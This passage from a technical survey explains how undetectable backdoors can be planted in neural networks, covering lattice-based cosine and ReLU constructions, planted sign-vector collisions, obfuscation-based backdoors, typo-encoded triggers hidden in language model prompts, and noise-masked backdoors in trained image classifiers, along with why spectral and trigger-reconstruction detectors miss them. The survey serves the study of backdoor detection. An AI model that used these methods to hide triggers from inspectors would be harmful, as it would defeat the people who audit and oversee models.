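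The main step of their proof turns a lattice problem into CLWE samples. Suppose $t=u+v$ is a target, where $u$ is an unknown lattice point and $v$ is the short offset to be found. If $y$ is a vector in the dual lattice, its inner product with every lattice point is a whole number. Since $\langle y,t\rangle=\langle y,u\rangle+\langle y,v\rangle$ and $\langle y,u\rangle$ is a whole number, $\langle y,t\rangle$ equals $\langle y,v\rangle$ mod 1. After some noise and rescaling, $y$ and this value form a CLWE sample whose secret points along $v$, so a CLWE solver can find the offset. A quantum procedure then uses this ability to produce shorter dual vectors, and repeating the two steps eventually gives vectors short enough to solve the original problem.

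Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) removed the need for a quantum computer in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*. They gave a direct classical reduction to CLWE from the older Learning With Errors problem (LWE), which is to solve noisy linear equations modulo a whole number. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on LWE, so an efficient detector for this backdoor would break that encryption too.

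### Only the random numbers change

Snoogle runs the random-features algorithm faithfully on the bank's data, so it could prove that it did. The proof would expose the backdoor only if it also certified where the random numbers came from.

Publishing the random numbers isn't enough, because they are the first-layer weights, which the inspector already has. The reduction above shows that no efficient test can detect that these weights came from the wrong distribution.

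### Why spectral tests fail

Several published backdoor detectors use spectral methods, which look for a direction in which data vary unusually. These methods work well against some kinds of data poisoning. To find a backdoor in the first-layer weights, such a test would have to detect unusual variance along $\omega$.

The layers barely change the variance along $\omega$. Even for layers half a standard deviation apart, much coarser than in the example above, a direct calculation puts this variance within about $10^{-32}$ of its normal value of 1. The random error in a variance estimated from $m$ vectors is about $\sqrt{2/m}$, so the inspector would need something like $10^{64}$ weight vectors to detect the difference. That number grows very fast as the layers get closer together. Bruna and colleagues show that measuring the covariance does solve CLWE, but in time around $e^{\|\omega\|^2}$,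 which is exponential in $n$ when $\omega$ has length $2\sqrt n$.

The extra vectors in a wider network don't help the inspector either. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) points out that, for suitable parameters, the pancakes problem remains intractable regardless of the number of samples. Some related problems, by contrast, have an easy algorithm once there are enough samples.

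The pattern is strong enough that someone who guessed $\omega$ could confirm it at once by checking that its inner products with the weight vectors were all close to half-integers. An inspector with unlimited time could try every candidate, so this backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

### The noise and the margin

The attacker can't make the inner products exactly half-integers, because without noise the secret is easy to find. Bruna and colleagues give an attack on CLWE that uses LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. From $n+1$ samples, LLL finds an integer combination of the vectors $g$ so short that its inner product with $\omega$ is a small fraction. The same combination of the $z$ values then gives that inner product exactly, with no unknown whole number left over. The result is a linear equation for $\omega$, and $n$ such equations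 determine it. The attack also works when the noise is exponentially small, so the noise has to be at least one over some polynomial in $n$.

This noise makes the flip slightly inexact. If an inner product is 7.501 instead of 7.5, the feature in the example becomes $-0.805$ instead of $-0.809$. A feature is off by at most $2\pi$ times the error in its inner product. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the errors in $m$ features shift the total by at most $\sqrt m$ times the largest error. The answer flips whenever the original total was further from zero than this maximum shift.

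Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume a margin, meaning that the total is at least one over some polynomial in $m$ on every valid input. The attacker can then choose noise small enough to stay below the margin but large enough to defeat LLL. If only some inputs have the margin, the guarantee covers only those. The remaining inputs are very close to the decision boundary, where standard methods for finding adversarial examples would work anyway.

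### How far the key moves an input

A key spread over all $d$ coordinates would have length $2\sqrt d$, which is no shorter than the distance at which adversarial examples are already expected from high-dimensional geometry. Goldwasser and colleagues shorten the key by hiding the pancakes in a random subset of $k=d^{1/c}$ coordinates, where $c$ is any constant, and filling the other coordinates of each weight vector with normally distributed numbers. The key is then zero outside the subset and has length $2\sqrt k$.

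With $d=10{,}000$ and $c=2$, the key changes 100 coordinates, typically by about 2 each, and has length 20. With $c=4$, it changes only 10 coordinates and has length about 6, but security rests on a lattice problem in $k$ dimensions, which is easy to solve when $k=10$. The theorem allows any constant $c$ because it describes what happens as $d$ grows. In a network of fixed size, an attacker who makes the change to the input smaller also makes the secret easier to find.

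Gupte and colleagues improved this trade-off by proving that CLWE stays hard for shorter and sparser secrets. If LWE resists sub-exponential-time algorithms, the length of the secret only has to grow slightly faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. The secret can't be much shorter than that, because the covariance attack becomes efficient once $\|\omega\|^2$ is proportional to $\log n$.

### A version for ReLU networks

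Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network with one layer of random ReLU features, $\max(\langle g_i,x\rangle,0)$. The network outputs $+1$ if the average of the features exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and training determines only $\tau$.

Here the attacker draws the weight vectors from a normal distribution with slightly more variance in one secret direction. The covariance matrix is $I+\theta\nu\nu^{T}$ instead of the identity $I$, where $\nu$ is a vector of length 1 with few nonzero entries and $\theta$ is a constant. Activate adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input for some number $\lambda$. This makes the inner products $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ more variable, and since ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, its average output goes up.

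For an input of length 1, the average is normally about 0.40. With $\theta=1$, $\lambda=3$ and an input at right angles to $\nu$, it rises to about 1.74, enough to pass a threshold of 1. The backdoor can only turn refusals into approvals.

Recognising the altered weights is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction of high variance that involves few coordinates. This problem is assumed to be hard because of the planted clique conjecture. In a random graph on $n$ points, each pair is joined with probability one half. Someone may also have joined every pair within a secret group of $k$ points. The conjecture is that, when $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, no efficient algorithm can tell whether they have done so.

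This version is more delicate than the pancake version because the variance along $\nu$ is larger, so an inspector with enough weight vectors could detect it with an ordinary spectral test. The proof therefore ties the number of features to the input dimension.

The key also gives its holder little advantage. In a clean network the average is proportional to the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by scaling the input up. Multiplying the example input by 4 moves it as far as the key did and gives an average of 1.60, which also passes the threshold. If both changes are limited to length 1, scaling raises the average to 0.80, while the key raises it to only 0.69.

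### What the key is worth

Both constructions cover only networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. Ordinary training would change those weights, and even small changes can disrupt the cosine backdoor. With a key of length 20, moving a weight vector by 0.0125 along the key's direction shifts its inner product with the key by 0.25, and the feature no longer changes sign cleanly.

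The backdoor is also easy to replicate, because the difference between a triggered input and its original is $\omega$. With a single such pair, the bank could prove the fraud by computing the inner product of $\omega$ with each first-layer weight vector. The fractional parts of these products would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a clean network, but would all be close to $\tfrac12$ in Snoogle's.

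Christ and Gunn object that an outsider can do better than the key holder in the cosine construction, even if the key stays secret. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength on a scale where values above one mean the key holder has an advantage, and the cosine backdoor scores below one.

A rough calculation suggests why. The features of two inputs at distance $r$ have a correlation of $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$, which is about $3\times10^{-9}$ at $r=1$. Moving an input by a distance of 1 in almost any direction therefore makes its new features nearly uncorrelated with the old ones, and the new total should be about as likely to be negative as positive. An outsider who tries a few such moves will probably find one that flips the answer. Changing a single coordinate by 1 should often be enough, whereas the key in the example changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. In large networks, the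 key can't be made as short as these moves, because its length has to grow faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$ to stay hidden.

The geometric bound of order $\sqrt d$ is only an upper limit, and in these networks the decision boundary is much closer.

The objection holds only for outsiders who have the model or can at least query it, and a loan applicant usually can't do either. The key works on an applicant's form at the first attempt, without access to the bank's classifier, so Snoogle would still have something to sell to applicants.

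## Deep networks whose backdoored and clean versions are statistically alike

The cosine backdoor works only in networks with one hidden layer, and an outsider who has the weights can do better than the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues removed both limitations in July 2026. Their construction covers a large class of deep networks, and its key gives the holder a power that no outsider can efficiently match. Even an inspector with unlimited computing time can barely do better than chance at telling a backdoored network from a clean one.

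The price is a different kind of control. The earlier triggers changed the model's answer with a small change to the input. Here the key holder makes a large change to the input and the output stays almost exactly the same. Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course, call such a pair of inputs a semantic collision and describe it as the dual of an ordinary adversarial example. (They also show that the cosine network can produce collisions if the attacker puts the pancakes at whole numbers.)

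Collisions matter most for embedding networks, which turn each image or text into a list of numbers so that a program can find similar items by comparing lists. Someone who can make collisions can alter an image substantially without the program detecting the difference. Snoogle's key would let a customer change every number on a successful application, in a pattern fixed by the key, and keep almost the same score, but it would no longer turn a refusal into an approval.

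### Total variation distance

If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of clean and backdoored models, the total variation distance between them is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It also equals the largest advantage any inspector can have in the guessing game, even with unlimited computing time. At a distance of 0.01, the best possible inspector wins 50.5% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues call a backdoor statistically undetectable if this distance, measured on the complete weights, tends to zero as the network grows.

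### Three conditions on the network

The network has the form $F(x)=g(Ax)$. The first layer is an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input coordinates into a much smaller number $m$, and $g$ is the rest of the network.

The first condition is that the entries of $A$ are independent standard normal numbers that training doesn't change. This is a reasonable design because a random compression approximately preserves the distances between points in any fixed, moderately sized set (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). But it can't preserve all distances, since it maps a high-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one, and the attacker exploits the distances it doesn't preserve.

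The second condition is that $g$ neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. For some positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\alpha\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\| .$$

The upper limit makes the key work by ensuring that two inputs that nearly coincide after the first layer still nearly coincide at the end. The lower limit stops outsiders from finding easy collisions in later layers. An ordinary ReLU would create such collisions because it sends every negative number to zero, but a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope such as 0.01, is acceptable. Training may change the later weight matrices freely as long as they don't compress their inputs or stretch some directions far more than others. Vafa (2026) points out in *Backdoors in ML* that there is no hard limit on depth. However, an ordinary ten-class classifier doesn't qualify, because at some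 point it has to compress hundreds of numbers into ten.

The third condition is that inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values from 0 to 255. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why both restrictions are needed. For a single row with weights 1 and $\pi$, anyone can find an exact collision if inputs can be real numbers, because changing the input by $(\pi,-1)$ leaves the output unchanged. Requiring whole numbers isn't enough, because $(22,-7)$ changes the output by only 0.009 and $(355,-113)$ by only 0.00003, and larger numbers can bring the change even closer to zero. But if each coordinate can change only by $-1$, 0 or 1, any change to the input changes the output by at least 1.

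### Planting the vector

The key is a random vector $z$ of $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. Its inner product with a row of $A$ is the sum of the weights marked $+$ minus the sum of those marked $-$. For randomly chosen signs, this difference is around $\sqrt n$ in size. The attacker wants signs that split every row into two nearly equal sums at once, with each difference at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value for some tiny $\kappa$.

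Searching for such signs in a given matrix is very hard. The attacker instead picks $z$ first and builds each row around it:

1. Draw a target difference $b$ from a normal distribution with variance $n$, restricted to values between $-\kappa\sqrt n$ and $\kappa\sqrt n$.
2. Draw an ordinary row $r$ of $n$ standard normal weights.
3. Use the row $a=r+\dfrac{b-\langle r,z\rangle}{n}\,z$, whose inner product with $z$ is exactly $b$.

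For example, let $z=(1,-1,-1,1)$ and $r=(0.8,-0.3,1.2,0.5)$. Their inner product is 0.4. If $b$ is practically zero, the attacker subtracts $0.1z$ and gets $(0.7,-0.2,1.3,0.4)$, whose inner product with $z$ is $0.7+0.2-1.3+0.4=0$. Each weight changes by 0.1 here, but in a row of $n$ weights the change is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ per weight, or 0.0003 for ten million inputs.

Activate adds $z$ to the input. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$ and $Az$ is almost zero, the first layer's output barely changes. By the second condition, the network's output barely changes either. The attacker trains the remaining layers honestly. This training can't make the backdoor easier to detect, because applying the same procedure to two distributions never increases the distance between them.

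A single before-and-after pair reveals $z$, so this backdoor is as easy to replicate as the cosine one.

### Why the matrix still looks random

It is tempting to think that the planted matrix is exactly normal, since the attacker only picked normal rows that happen to suit $z$. The trouble is overcounting. Call a sign vector suitable for $A$ if it splits every row within the limit, and let $N(A)$ be the number of suitable vectors. A matrix with three suitable vectors can arise from three choices of $z$, so planting makes it three times as likely, relative to an honest draw, as a matrix with only one. Planting therefore multiplies the honest probability of each matrix by $N(A)/\mathbb E[N]$, which gives

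$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}-1\right| ,$$

with both averages taken over honest matrices. If half of all honest matrices had one suitable vector and half had three, the distance would be 0.25. If the counts were 99 and 101, it would be 0.005. So the backdoor is well hidden if nearly every honest matrix has about the same number of suitable vectors.

A given sign vector passes one row with probability about $0.8\kappa$, and there are $2^n$ sign vectors, so the average number that pass all $m$ rows is $\mathbb E[N]\approx 2^n(0.8\kappa)^m$. If the attacker sets $\kappa=C\cdot2^{-n/m}$, this comes to $(0.8C)^m$. With $C=2.5$, an honest matrix has $2^m$ suitable vectors on average.

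A large average could still hide wild variation, so the proof also needs the average of $N^2$, which counts pairs of suitable vectors. If the two vectors in a pair passed or failed independently, the count would hardly vary. They are slightly dependent, because two random sign vectors have a correlation $\rho$ of about $1/\sqrt n$. This raises the chance that both pass a given row by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Over $m$ rows, the factor is about $1+m\rho^2/2$, and since $\rho^2$ averages $1/n$,

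$$\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}\approx 1+\frac{m}{2n}.$$

The count therefore typically deviates from its average by a fraction of about $\sqrt{m/2n}$, and the distance is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The rigorous bound also has a term that shrinks exponentially in $m$ and a logarithmic factor that comes from handling pairs that agree or disagree in most positions.

### Clean networks contain the same collisions

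A planted matrix always has a suitable vector, and because the distance is small, nearly all honest matrices must have one too. At a distance of 0.01, at least 99% of them must. If honest matrices often had none, an inspector with unlimited time could try all $2^n$ sign vectors and declare a matrix clean whenever the search failed.

A clean compressing layer usually has many vectors that work as well as $z$, so finding one doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, unlike finding the key in the pancake construction. A network here can be "clean" only in the sense that nobody planted such a vector.

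The argument was used earlier outside machine learning. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved that, when $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$ and the matrix entries are $\pm1$, any event whose probability tends to zero for honest matrices also does so for planted ones, and vice versa. They also showed that a typical suitable vector is isolated, meaning that changing up to some fixed fraction of its signs never produces another suitable vector.

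### What the key holder can do that others can't

Let $\delta_0$ be the largest gap between the two outputs in any of the key holder's collisions, and let $\delta_1$ be a gap so small that an efficient outsider has only a negligible probability of finding two inputs whose outputs are that close. The *strength* of the backdoor is $\delta_1/\delta_0$, which is below 1 for the cosine backdoor.

The definition has to limit the outsider's computing power, because an outsider with unlimited time could try every sign vector and find $z$ or something as good, and the strength would never exceed 1. The backdoor is hidden even from outsiders with unlimited computing power, but it gives its owner an advantage only over those limited to efficient algorithms.

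The best known efficient methods do much worse than $z$. One goes through the columns of $A$ in order and gives each the sign that keeps the running total shorter. Each new column adds about $m$ to the total's squared length, and choosing the better sign subtracts about 1.6 times the current length. These effects cancel when the length is about $0.63m$, so more columns don't help.

A proof also shows that outsiders can't do much better. Suppose an algorithm could find a vector $x$ of small whole numbers with $Ax$ close enough to zero. Take a CLWE problem in which each Gaussian vector $g_j$ comes with a number $t_j$. Use the $g_j$ as the columns of $A$, find $x$, and compute $\sum_j x_jt_j$ mod 1. If the $t_j$ depend on a secret $s$, the sum equals $\langle s,Ax\rangle$ plus a little noise, which is near a whole number because $Ax$ is tiny. If the $t_j$ are random, the sum is equally likely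 to be anywhere between 0 and 1. So the algorithm would solve CLWE, and with it the lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor.

*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) obtained a tighter result directly from lattice problems. Suitable sign vectors exist for $\kappa$ around $2^{-n/m}$, while efficient algorithms reach about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The paper proved that no efficient algorithm can reach $(m/n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, if $n$ is a large enough power of $m$ and the lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

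### A case with $n/m=10{,}000$

Suppose the network takes ten million input values, about as many as a 3.3-megapixel colour photograph, and compresses them to $m=1{,}000$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between clean and backdoored networks is $\sqrt{1/10{,}000}=0.01$.

The strength grows like $2^{n/m}=2^{10{,}000}$, a number with about 3,000 digits. The theorem divides this by roughly $\sqrt{nm}$, which is only $10^5$ here, and by another factor for each layer. With a leaky slope of 0.01 and well-behaved weight matrices, that factor is 100, so a hundred layers would remove about 200 of the 3,000 digits. In the first layer, the length of $Az$ is about 100,000 for a random sign vector, about 630 for the vector found by the column-by-column method, and about $10^{-3005}$ for the planted vector.

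Real networks couldn't store weights precisely enough for that. I estimate roughly that rounding them to 32-bit numbers would leave a difference of around $10^{-4}$ in each row. The key holder would still do better than the column-by-column method by a factor of several hundred thousand, but reaching an astronomical strength requires weights with thousands of digits.

The distance of 0.01 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. It shrinks only polynomially, so halving it takes four times as many inputs per first-layer output. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a fast test, based on the sum of all the squared weights, that comes close to the limit. Fixing each row's inner product with $z$ removes one of its $n$ independent sources of variation, so the sum averages $mn-m$ instead of $mn$. Here that is a drop of 1,000 from ten billion, against random variation of about 141,000,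 which gives the test an advantage of about 0.003. The test is useless to a bank with one network, but an inspector with tens of thousands of separately trained networks from Snoogle could average the results and detect the fraud. This backdoor is therefore detectable by the stricter standard of negligible advantage.

### The key as proof of who trained the model

An honest developer can use the same technique to identify copies of its own network. If the developer plants $z$ during training and later finds a copy under another company's name, it can reveal $z$ as proof of origin. The proof is $n$ bits long, and anyone can check it with one matrix multiplication, by applying the first layer to $z$ and confirming that the result is almost zero. Nobody could have found such a vector efficiently from the weights, so whoever holds it almost certainly took part in making the matrix.

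Unlike the signature watermark that Ngo and colleagues attached to image classifiers, this mark isn't a separate block that a thief can cut out. But in this simple form it works only once, because publishing $z$ gives everyone both the proof and the backdoor. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it, would avoid this.

A thief could also obscure the mark by adding noise to the weights. In the example above, adding random noise of size 0.01 to every first-layer weight would typically change that layer's outputs by about 1%, but it would raise the length of $Az$ to about 1,000, which is worse than the 630 anyone can reach without the key.

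### Tests on small networks

Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their embedding network compresses the 784 pixels to 256 numbers with a frozen first layer, and a penalty during training keeps the later layers from distorting distances. A linear classifier that uses the embeddings is about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They added a multiple of $z$ to make the change to the image larger. Making the test images greyer, to keep every pixel in range, lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. With suitable settings, the colliding images were orders of magnitude closer together in the embedding than other images of the same kind of clothing.

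The demonstration shows that a network can meet the three conditions and still learn something useful, but not that the backdoor is hidden at this size. With about three inputs per first-layer output, someone using the sum-of-squares test should win the guessing game roughly 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues left the exact distance for particular networks to future work.

They also tested how well outsiders can find collisions, using single layers with $n=100$. The table gives the length of $Az$, on a common scale, for the planted vector and for the best vector found by each of three methods, two of which had 100 attempts each.

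| Rows $m$ | Planted vector | Shortest single column | Column-by-column signs | Rounding an exact real solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector did between 200 and 400 million times better than the next best vector. A fourth method, the lattice algorithm LLL, will find $z$ if $\kappa$ is small enough for $z$ to stand out from all other candidates. In tests with up to 50 columns and 3.3 columns per row, it failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make it fail in larger cases. That seems optimistic, because cryptanalysts run lattice reduction at higher precision in much larger dimensions, and stronger algorithms than LLL exist.

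These planted vectors are also far better than any that an honest matrix of that size would contain. At $n=100$ and $m=30$, the theorem allows a $\kappa$ of around 0.1, and the experiment used one around a billion times smaller. An inspector with unlimited time could therefore recognise the backdoored matrices by searching for $z$. Every row of a backdoored matrix passed a standard test of normality, but that test checks each row separately and doesn't search for a vector that works on all of them. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can distinguish backdoored matrices from honest ones, which would make much stronger backdoors practical, but they haven't proved it.

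## Backdoors in obfuscated networks, trained image classifiers and language models

The cosine and sign-vector backdoors both need a random first layer that training doesn't change, and most networks have no such layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to backdoor any network, provided that honest sellers obfuscate their networks before releasing them. Two papers from May 2026 take a more practical approach and alter the weights of ordinary trained image classifiers.

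### Indistinguishability obfuscation

To obfuscate a program is to rewrite it so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, the new code would reveal nothing that someone couldn't learn by running it. In 2001 Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An iO algorithm turns one Boolean circuit (a network of AND, OR and NOT gates) into another, under two conditions:

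- The new circuit gives the same output as the old one on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage.

For example, "$x$ AND $y$" always gives the same output as "NOT((NOT $x$) OR (NOT $y$))". If someone pads the first circuit with idle gates to match the size of the second, then obfuscates one of the two, nobody can efficiently tell which one they obfuscated.

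iO is easy if the obfuscator has unlimited time. As *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) explains, it can go through all circuits of the given size in a fixed order and output the first one that computes the right function. Equivalent circuits of the same size then give identical results. For an efficient version, Kalavasis and colleagues point to a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai, which rests on well-studied hardness assumptions.

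The second condition covers only circuits that agree on *every* input. A backdoored classifier differs from the clean one on its triggers, so iO at first seems useless to the attacker.

### A signature check that might as well not exist

An honest seller trains a network, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back to a network. The conversions round numbers to a fixed precision, which slightly changes the network's output. A dishonest seller follows the same steps but adds a check to the circuit before obfuscating it.

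The check splits the input into its high-order bits $u$, which carry the visible content, and its low-order bits, which it reads as a seed $s$ and a signature $\sigma$. If $C$ is the clean circuit and $c$ is the output the attacker wants, the backdoored circuit is

$$\tilde C(u,s,\sigma)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } G(s)=r \text{ and Verify}(\mathsf{vk},u,\sigma)\text{ accepts}\\ C(u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

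Here $G$ is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The attacker picks a secret seed $s^*$ and stores $r=G(s^*)$ in the circuit. The backdoor key consists of $s^*$ and the signing key. To use it, the holder writes $s^*$ and a signature on $u$ into the low-order bits. In a photograph, a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature would fit into the last two bits of 320 colour values, changing each by at most 3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

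The proof replaces $r$ with a truly random string of $2\lambda$ bits. No efficient inspector can detect the change, because that would require distinguishing the generator's output from random bits. There are only $2^\lambda$ seeds and $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the chance that any seed produces the new $r$ is at most $2^{-\lambda}$. If no seed produces it, no input passes the check, and the circuit computes the same function as $C$. iO therefore makes the obfuscated circuit indistinguishable from an obfuscated clean one. Converting both circuits to networks in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart, so the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

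A signature check alone would not be enough for this argument. Every message has a valid signature, even if nobody can find it without the key, so the circuit would still differ from $C$ on some inputs.

The seed alone would not make the backdoor non-replicable, since anyone who saw one triggered input could copy $s^*$ into another. The signature prevents this, as it did in the black-box construction. So if iO and one-way functions exist, an obfuscated network can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, which answers the question Goldwasser and colleagues left open.

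### Why nobody is selling such networks

The guarantee compares the backdoored network with an honest one that has also been obfuscated. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this makes the honest models contrived, because they must contain obfuscated circuits. The honest seller also has to add idle gates to match the size of the attacker's circuit, or the inspector could tell the two networks apart by size. The theorem would not cover a bank that insisted on receiving the network as it came out of training.

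Kalavasis and colleagues reply that sellers have good reasons to obfuscate. Weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data, and software companies already ship compiled programs without the source code. This seems a fair argument about incentives, though sellers don't need this kind of obfuscation to protect their secrets, since they can keep the weights on their own servers. If sellers did adopt it, reading the weights would help little more than querying the model when looking for a backdoor.

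The other obstacle is the size of obfuscated programs. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews how it has come down. For a program of size $s$, early constructions produced output of size around $s^{10.92}$, and later ones $s^5$. Even at $s^5$, ignoring constants, a million-gate circuit would grow to $10^{30}$ gates. In a more recent scheme, output size grows only slightly faster than linearly, but it depends on the length of a proof that the two circuits are equivalent as well as on circuit size. The proof needed here would have to show that no seed produces a given random string, and it isn't obvious that a short one exists. The constants can also be enormous even when the growth rate is good, and both Bogdanov and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues still describe iO as impractical.

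### Secret messages in prompts

Text has no low-order bits to change, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume one function that takes a prompt and a secret string of bits and returns an altered prompt, and a second that recovers the bits from that prompt. Their example uses a dictionary that lists a common typo for each word, where the correct spelling stands for 0 and the typo for 1.

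The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one. It decodes hidden bits from every prompt, and the malicious model answers if those bits are the secret seed. The generator and iO hide the backdoor as before. If the malicious model is a separate network of the same size, the honest seller would have to pad its circuit to about twice its natural size.

The proof is sound given the assumption, but the formal definition of that assumption requires only that the bits can be recovered for every prompt and every secret. It doesn't require the altered prompt to keep its meaning or look innocent, which an attacker would care about most. With the typo dictionary, a random 128-bit seed needs a prompt of at least 128 words, with about 64 of them misspelt. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that a spelling corrector placed in front of the model would destroy the trigger, but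 they expect modified attacks to get round such fixes.

This version also drops the signature, because it isn't clear which part of a text the attacker should sign. Anyone who can decode one triggered prompt can therefore reuse the seed. The paper leaves non-replicable backdoors for language models as an open problem.

### Noise as a stand-in for a clean model

For networks that someone has already trained, Choudhary and colleagues use noisy copies of the original as their clean models. Their attack leaves most of the classifier alone, including the layers that turn an image into a list of features. It changes only the fully connected layers at the end, where each neuron has its own column of incoming weights $w$. In the simplest case there is one such layer, with one neuron per class. The attacker picks a secret direction $s$ with few nonzero entries and replaces the columns with

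$$\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi s ,$$

where $\eta$ is normal noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every entry, and $\xi$ is a random coefficient with variance $\sigma^2$, drawn separately for each column. The trigger is a faint pattern, the same for every image, that moves the features along $s$. If it moves them by 5, and the coefficients for three classes are $0.9$, $-0.2$ and $-0.4$, the noise aside, the class scores change by $4.5$, $-1$ and $-2$. The attacker gives the largest coefficient to the target class.

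The theorem compares the backdoored network with a clean model that differs from the original network. In the clean model, each column $w$ that the attack would change becomes $w+\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh noise, without the $\xi s$ term.

An inspector who knows the original weights can subtract them and divide by $\tau$. The result is standard normal noise if the network is clean, and noise with extra variance $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ along $s$ if it is backdoored. Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem behind the ReLU backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. If this problem is hard, every efficient inspector's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, though not necessarily fast enough to be negligible.

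Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used the CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs) datasets. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and the share of triggered images classified as the target class, both in percent.

| Data | Network | Original accuracy | With noise only | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success |
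|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
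| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The accuracy results are a problem for the claim of undetectability. Noise alone barely lowers accuracy, but the backdoor lowers it by between 6 and 9 points on average in the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models. An inspector who knows the original model's accuracy could catch many of these models by counting their mistakes on labelled images.

This is because the tested backdoors are much stronger than the theorem allows. The theorem requires the backdoor strength $\theta$ to be small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ is the number of nonzero entries in $s$ and $t$ is the number of changed columns. For ResNet-18, with $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, that expression is about 17, but the experiments used values of $\theta$ between roughly 9,000 and 26,000. At that strength, an inspector with the original weights could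 subtract them and see that most of the changes lie almost along a single line, whereas plain noise would make them nearly perpendicular to one another. Choudhary and colleagues argue that $\theta$ doesn't grow faster than $k$ from one network to the next, which they call compatible with the theorem, but that trend doesn't make the backdoors in these nine sets of models hard to detect.

The three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger and flag the model if the result looks suspicious, did badly. Neural Cleanse flagged about a third of the backdoored models and a third of the noisy reference models. FeatureRE flagged nearly everything in some settings and nothing in others. UNICORN did somewhat better, flagging 31% of the backdoored models and 17% of the reference models. These results show that trigger reconstruction misses this attack, but they don't test the theorem.

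After 20 passes of further training on a few hundred clean images, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet and ViT models, but its success rate on ResNet-18 with SVHN fell from 80.4% to 3.1%. Accuracy recovered quickly whether or not the attack still worked, so a buyer who saw it recover could easily conclude, wrongly, that the backdoor was gone.

### Strengthening a direction that is already there

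In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) criticise the noisy reference model because its weights are unlike those that ordinary training produces. Their own attack doesn't need a reference model because they don't try to prove that it is undetectable.

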